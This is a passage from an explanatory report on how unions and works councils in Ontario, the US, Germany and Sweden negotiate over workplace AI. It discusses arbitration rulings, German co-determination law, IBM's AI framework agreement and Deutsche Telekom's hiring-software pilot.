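In 2026, the Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU), which represents more than 200,000 public workers, sought a contract clause for 14,000 hospital employees. The clause would require hospitals to tell the union in advance about their "anticipated" use of AI. Talks with the Ontario Hospital Association failed, and in August the dispute went to an arbitration board.

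Ontario's hospital workers generally can't strike, so when negotiations fail, a board settles the terms of a new contract through a process called interest arbitration. Boards usually try to reproduce what the parties would have agreed to in free bargaining, which makes them cautious about granting one side something new.

The board rejected OPSEU's proposal. According to Global News, the board thought the existing language on technological change was enough to cover AI and the new duty was too "onerous". The board said that AI is everywhere in high-tech equipment and that outside companies often guard the details as intellectual property, so hospitals would find it "nearly impossible" to give notice of all anticipated use.

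Its point about equipment is strong. A hospital may buy a scanner whose maker uses AI to sharpen the images, or receive a software update that adds AI to a pump it has owned for years. Staff might not know about the AI, and a notice for every such device would bury the few that matter to workers. The point about intellectual property is weaker, because a hospital can tell a union that it plans to schedule nurses with software without revealing how the software works.

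OPSEU kept its existing rights. If a hospital introduces AI that changes jobs, the union can still rely on the technological change clause and file a grievance if the hospital ignores it. But the union failed to get earlier and wider notice that might have helped it influence a purchase before the hospital signed a contract.

### Why one union won

The Politico arbitrator decided whether the company had complied with a clause it had already accepted, while the Ontario board had to decide whether to impose a clause that the hospitals opposed. It is much easier for a union to have an arbitrator enforce an agreed clause than impose a new one, so the hardest part of the Politico victory was negotiating the 2024 contract.

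Politico's duty starts when the company intends to introduce AI that would materially affect union members' jobs, while OPSEU's demand, at least as the board described it, covered any anticipated use of AI. The guild could also point to specific errors and two named products, whereas OPSEU was asking about harm that had not happened yet.

A narrower proposal might have had a better chance in Ontario. It could have covered only AI that affects job duties, schedules, monitoring, pay or discipline, and required hospitals to report what they knew about a system rather than everything about how the supplier's product works. The board might still have said that the existing clause covered such systems, but OPSEU could have used that answer in a later grievance.

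### Why employers resist

Employers often say that the technology changes too fast for a multi-year contract. Tyson Evans, an executive at the investigative news organisation ProPublica, told CJR that it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". ProPublica's staff had struck for a day in April 2026, partly over AI. The company had promised not to use AI to make digital replicas of employees' work, but did not want explicit guarantees about AI in the contract.

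The objection has some force against a clause that bans a particular use for three years, since the tool might become safe and helpful in that time. It is much weaker against requirements for notice and bargaining. Politico's contract says the company "may adopt new AI technology" but requires it to notify the guild, bargain and keep a person involved, whatever the technology.

The New York Times forbids the use of generative AI in its newsroom without human guidance and review. But in April 2026 its managers were reluctant to put that rule in the contract, again because they wanted flexibility. For the union, that flexibility is a problem because management can change a policy by itself, and an arbitrator usually can't enforce a policy that isn't in the contract. Managers did offer terms on digital replicas and addressed the use of AI in performance reviews.

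Politico's contract wording suggests a compromise: AI used in newsgathering must comply with the company's own standards of journalistic ethics. The company can update those standards as the technology changes, but violating the standards in force also breaches the contract. An employer would still dislike having an outsider interpret its ethics code, and a union would have to watch for changes that weakened it.

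Two other employers, CBS and the small Vermont news site VTDigger, ratified contracts with AI protections in spring 2026, so neither an employer's size nor the pace of change rules out such a clause.

### Workers without a contract

About 10% of American workers belong to a union, including about 6% of those in the private sector. If 38% of union members have a contract provision on automated management, they make up roughly 4% of all workers. In Canada, unions cover around 30% of the workforce.

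Among the nine industries that Hertel-Fernandez could compare, those where workers reported the most automated management and surveillance, such as retail and transport, were generally not those where union members most often reported contract provisions about it. He concludes that workers without a union need legislation as well. American unions have also pursued such laws, including in California.

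The Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the labour movement, wants Congress to make collective bargaining easier. Its brief *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published with the AFL-CIO's technology institute and two other groups in November 2026, argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs but need unions to win protection. The brief recommends the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. An earlier Economic Policy Institute report, *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, combined that bill with bans on the most harmful uses of AI and help for workers to find better jobs. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, also puts stronger bargaining rights first among its AI priorities.

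The PRO Act would fine employers that retaliate against organisers, extend labour law to more contractors and let a new union take stalled talks on a first contract to binding arbitration. The House of Representatives passed versions of the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. The bill would mainly help workers get a union and a contract. It would do less to settle which AI systems an employer must bargain over, or to let unions bargain over the employer's decision itself rather than only its effects.

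Arbitration could still help workers get a first contract sooner. Politico's journalists formed their union in 2021 and had no contract until 2024. Under the PRO Act, they could have sought a binding decision earlier. But the arbitration panel would have had much the same task as the Ontario board, which declined to give hospital workers a notice clause that their employers had refused.

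## German works councils: agreement before a system is used

Where employees have elected a works council, German law requires the employer to tell it in advance about the use of AI. If the software can monitor staff, the employer also needs the council's agreement, or a decision from a conciliation board, before using it. Ontario's hospital union failed to win a clause requiring hospitals to give it similar advance notice.

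### Councils and unions

A works council represents all the employees at a site, whether or not they belong to a union. Its powers come from the Works Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English translation. The Act forbids strikes between a council and an employer and requires both to negotiate "with an earnest desire to reach agreement". A union, by contrast, represents its members, can strike, and often negotiates pay for a whole industry.

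A works agreement is a contract between the council and the employer. It generally can't cover pay or other conditions that unions normally settle in collective agreements, but it can cover how an employer uses scoring software. It binds the employer directly, and an employee can't waive her rights under it unless the council consents.

Councils and unions work closely together. Council members can stay active in their union, and union delegates can attend staff meetings as advisers. Unions also supply knowledge that a single council may lack. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a handbook from the metalworkers' union IG Metall, offers councils framework agreements on AI. IBM's German council based its negotiations on research the company had done with the service-sector union ver.di and the labour ministry.

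Most German workplaces, especially small ones, have no council. Public authorities have staff councils instead, under separate laws. Zöllner (2024) notes in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* that the federal law on staff councils has no specific rules on AI. Some observers want parliament to add them, though he asks whether public employees are worse off without them.

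### Software that could monitor someone

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Act requires the council's agreement to "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". German courts apply this to any device that is suitable for monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. Loschelder (2024), a law firm, explains that the rule protects employees' personality rights, which include privacy, and stops employers from making employees the objects of surveillance technology. The broad reading also makes practical sense, because an employer that collects data for one purpose can later use it for another.

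The rule therefore covers a great deal of ordinary software. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, says 80% of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour. *KI verstehen, bewerten und begrenzen* (Seibold and Grasy, 2022), a profile of IBM's agreement, says the council's right extends to a whole software product even if only one part of it can monitor anyone.

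In July 2024 the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), Germany's highest labour court, applied the rule to headsets that let managers listen to conversations between staff. Its decision, *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2024), held that the employer needed works council agreement even if nobody recorded the conversations. The local council that had asked for a ban still lost. SHRM's *Germany*, a report from an association of HR professionals, explains that the headsets affected several sites, so the right to agree belonged to the company-wide council.

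The legal journal Betriebs-Berater (2024) reports that the same ruling recognised that a council usually has no right under no. 6 if nobody can link the data to individual employees. The rule would cover a score for each packer in a warehouse, but probably not a screen showing the warehouse's total output.

### When the two sides can't agree

If negotiations fail, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. The employer and the council each appoint the same number of members, and they agree on an independent chair or ask the labour court to choose one. The chair votes only if the members' first vote is tied and they have discussed the matter again. The board's decision replaces an agreement, but either side has two weeks to ask a court to rule that the board exceeded its powers. The employer pays for the board.

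Unlike an American employer, a German employer can't impose its final offer on these matters once talks reach a genuine deadlock. But the board can approve a system over the council's objections, so the council doesn't have an absolute veto.

If the warehouse that scores its packers were in Germany, its works council could demand that time spent at a broken conveyor not count towards the score, and that a manager talk to a worker before acting on a low score. If the company refused, the conciliation board would decide. If the company started using the software before the dispute was settled, the council could ask a labour court for an injunction. *Fall 4*, a model answer for law students from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, sets out the conditions for such a claim.

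An injunction may come too late for some workers. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung* (2021), if an employer violates a council's rights, the council can have the unlawful situation ended but not its consequences undone. The council could stop the scoring, but a packer who had already lost his job would have to challenge the dismissal himself.

Enforcement can also be slow. In 2019 a court ordered a hospital operator to stop taking certain measures without its works council. Loschelder's *BAG* (2026) reports that the two sides were still in court over enforcement in September 2025, when the Federal Labour Court said that judges must interpret the order to work out exactly what it prohibits. A council that wants to stop a particular use of software would be wise to ask for an order that describes that use precisely.

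A works council can't approve everything, even if it is willing to. One works agreement allowed an employer to record and analyse employees' individual work steps throughout their working hours. In *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017), the Bundesarbeitsgericht treated this as a serious intrusion on the employees' personality rights. Software that logs every item a packer handles during a shift might face the same objection.

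### What parliament added in 2021

In 2021 parliament amended the Works Constitution Act to mention AI. A council normally has to show that it needs an outside expert, but the law now presumes this need when the council has to assess AI. The council must still agree on the details with the employer. Zöllner notes that lawmakers assumed the expert would work for one day, which seems very little for a complex hiring system.

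Employers must also tell the council in good time about plans to use AI in working procedures, provide the necessary documents, and consult it early enough for its suggestions to affect the plans. This duty covers even AI that can't monitor anyone, but it gives the council no power to block the plans. It goes further than the EU's AI Act, which only requires employers to inform workers' representatives.

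The third amendment concerns guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. These guidelines need the council's consent, and parliament made clear that they still need it if an employer uses AI to draft them. At sites with more than 500 employees, the council can demand that the employer draw up such guidelines. In companies with more than 20 eligible voters, it can also refuse consent to a hire or transfer that violates them. It has less power over individual dismissals, where the employer must hear its views but can go ahead despite its objection.

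Council members and their experts must not disclose trade secrets that the employer has identified as confidential. This duty weakens the argument, which the Ontario board accepted, that suppliers' intellectual property makes advance notice unworkable. But an employer can't share details that its supplier never gave it.

### ChatGPT on private accounts

A medical technology company wanted its staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools. It published guidelines on its intranet and let employees use private accounts, voluntarily and at their own expense, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court for a temporary injunction against the tools and the guidelines, but the court refused on 16 January 2024.

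The council relied on its rights over employees' conduct, monitoring technology and health protection, and LexBlog reports that the court rejected all three claims. Bird & Bird's *Erstes Urteil zu Rechten des Betriebsrats bei Einsatz von künstlicher Intelligenz* explains that the judges saw no risk of surveillance because staff used the tools voluntarily and only through a browser. The employer had also provided no AI infrastructure of its own, as Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) stresses, so it could hardly monitor staff through accounts it didn't control.

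The result would probably be different if a company bought its own accounts and could see what each employee typed. The ruling also gives employers an incentive to leave staff to use private accounts, because this avoids negotiation, even though the company then has less control over what happens to its information.

A lower court made the decision in urgent proceedings, and no higher court appears to have confirmed or narrowed it in 2025 or 2026. The headset ruling six months later didn't concern AI, but it confirmed the broad reading of no. 6 for equipment that employers provide.

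### IBM's five categories

In 2019 IBM wanted to introduce an AI system worldwide that would suggest to managers what pay rises to give employees. The works council for its German group, which had about 7,000 employees, expected many more such systems and negotiated a framework agreement to cover them. The agreement sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to employees. This account comes from *Regelung der Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) bei IBM von 2020* (Remers, 2023), a presentation by the council's chair.

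| Category | Risk | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None or low | Suggesting books or training courses | The council checks the system and lists it on the intranet |
| 3 and 4 | Medium or high | Career planning or pay recommendations | The two sides agree detailed terms; an ethics council must advise on category 4 |
| 5 | Very high | Automated decisions without human control | Banned |

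The employer answers a set of questions about each system, and the council then chooses the category. Management resisted category 5 for a long time because it amounted to a ban. The agreement has no fixed definition of AI, so management and the council decide together whether a system counts as AI. Remers says the council makes the final decision if they disagree.

People must make the final decision. A manager may follow or reject a pay recommendation, and employees should receive information that helps them question it. Staff can report a suggestion that makes no sense, and they have a right to have it corrected if it is obviously wrong. The ethics council, which includes AI specialists and representatives of management, the works council and disabled employees, can press for a change to the recommendation or the system. Software changes also seem to go back to the works council, because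 the AI agreement builds on an older one that covers both the introduction and extension of IT systems.

These rules have had little practical testing. Remers reported in September 2023 that IBM Germany had no critical AI in use. The right to correction looks useful, but nobody knew then how often employees would use it or whether managers would reject bad recommendations.

### Deutsche Telekom's hiring software

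Deutsche Telekom introduced Eightfold, which scores how well people match a job, to speed up recruitment. The company had about 4,000 vacancies in 2024, and recruiters needed six working days to draw up a shortlist and about 40 more to choose someone. In early 2024, the group works council signed a pilot agreement covering the system (Bargmann, 2025, *KI-unterstützte Prozesse im Personalmanagement*).

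The software may compare people only on job title, experience, education and skills. It stores details such as age, sex and disability but must not use them for matching. Recruiters can change the job requirements it uses. People make all staffing decisions, and they must apply local rules that the software does not take into account, such as those favouring disabled applicants.

The fixed criteria could still hide good candidates. Someone who has changed careers may have the ability but not the expected job titles, so the software may never show her application to a recruiter. British applicants whom software rated red were in a similar position. Bargmann also asks how independent a final decision can be when software has carried out every earlier step.

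Giovanni Suriano, who chairs the council's IT committee, worries that recruiters will accept recommendations unchecked. During the pilot, recruiters had to work with both the old and new systems, while management expected the same efficiency. The agreement gives recruiters the authority to disagree with a recommendation, but it doesn't seem to guarantee them time to check it.

Deutsche Telekom can't make the pilot permanent on its own. Each module has its own end date, and the two sides must evaluate the results and negotiate again. Until then, the four criteria stop the self-learning software from using other data. In theory the council could demand the system's removal, but Bargmann doubts that a conciliation board would order it for such a large system.

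Employers may prefer looser terms. *Betriebsvereinbarung Nutzung von KI-Systemen* (2025), a model agreement from the Bavarian business association vbw, treats updates as already covered unless they fundamentally change something the council agreed to, so the employer and council don't have to negotiate over each security fix. But an update that gave more weight to job titles could change who is shortlisted without changing the four criteria, and the two sides might disagree about whether that was fundamental.

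### Delay, expertise and secrecy

Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) warns companies that council rights can significantly affect the timing of AI projects. Luther's *Dauerbrenner Software vs. Mitbestimmung*, from another law firm, accuses some councils of obstruction and the courts of being too rigid. Bitkom, a digital industry association, has asked parliament to limit no. 6 to cases where an employer actually uses data to monitor staff. That would exempt a lot of harmless software, but councils would have to find out, after a system was in place, how managers were using the data.

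Suriano says that works councils have to put up with a "black box" whose algorithm keeps changing, and that the employer sometimes doesn't know what it is buying. Management has told his council that a feature was technically impossible even though it was available under a different licence. Bargmann adds that international companies may test a system abroad first and then say it is too late to adapt it for Germany.

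Works councils can lack the expertise to examine a system even when they have access to it. Deutsche Telekom's management objects that councils hardly use the system logins they ask for, and Bargmann concedes that many members lack the technical skills. IBM's council was unusually well placed because its working group included three software developers. In *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, a talk at an event for works councils, Kuttner (2026) proposes that systems go through compulsory stages, from demonstration to full use, so that councils can try them out before employers roll them out.

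### Do councils slow adoption or improve jobs?

There is little good evidence on either question. DGB's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a newsletter from Germany's main union federation, reports that reliable studies of AI's effects on employees, firms and the quality of work are rare. HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), from a research centre in Bochum, argues that it works better to introduce AI jointly, but does not measure the effect.

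IBM's negotiations lasted from October 2019 to July 2020, although the resulting agreement was meant to make later negotiations quicker. Deutsche Telekom's took 20 days of meetings, starting in summer 2023. Both companies would have needed some of that time anyway to test the software and prepare their data, so these figures don't measure the delay caused by negotiating.

Comparing firms with and without councils would not settle the matter either, because large firms are more likely to have councils and also tend to buy more software. A better study would follow one company as it introduced the same system in several countries, recording start dates, hiring errors and employees' views of their work. The OECD experiment mentioned earlier is too small to settle either question.

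### Sweden's union route

Sweden has no separate works councils, so local union branches negotiate with employers under a national law on co-determination and within sectoral collective agreements. An employer must negotiate with the union before making important changes to its operations, which could include introducing software that scores staff. If they can't agree, the union can take the matter to its national organisation, but the employer can usually decide after those talks. A German council is stronger at that point because the conciliation board can impose terms on the employer. Sectoral agreements reach further, since a clause on AI could protect packers at a small warehouse where, in Germany, staff might never have elected a council.
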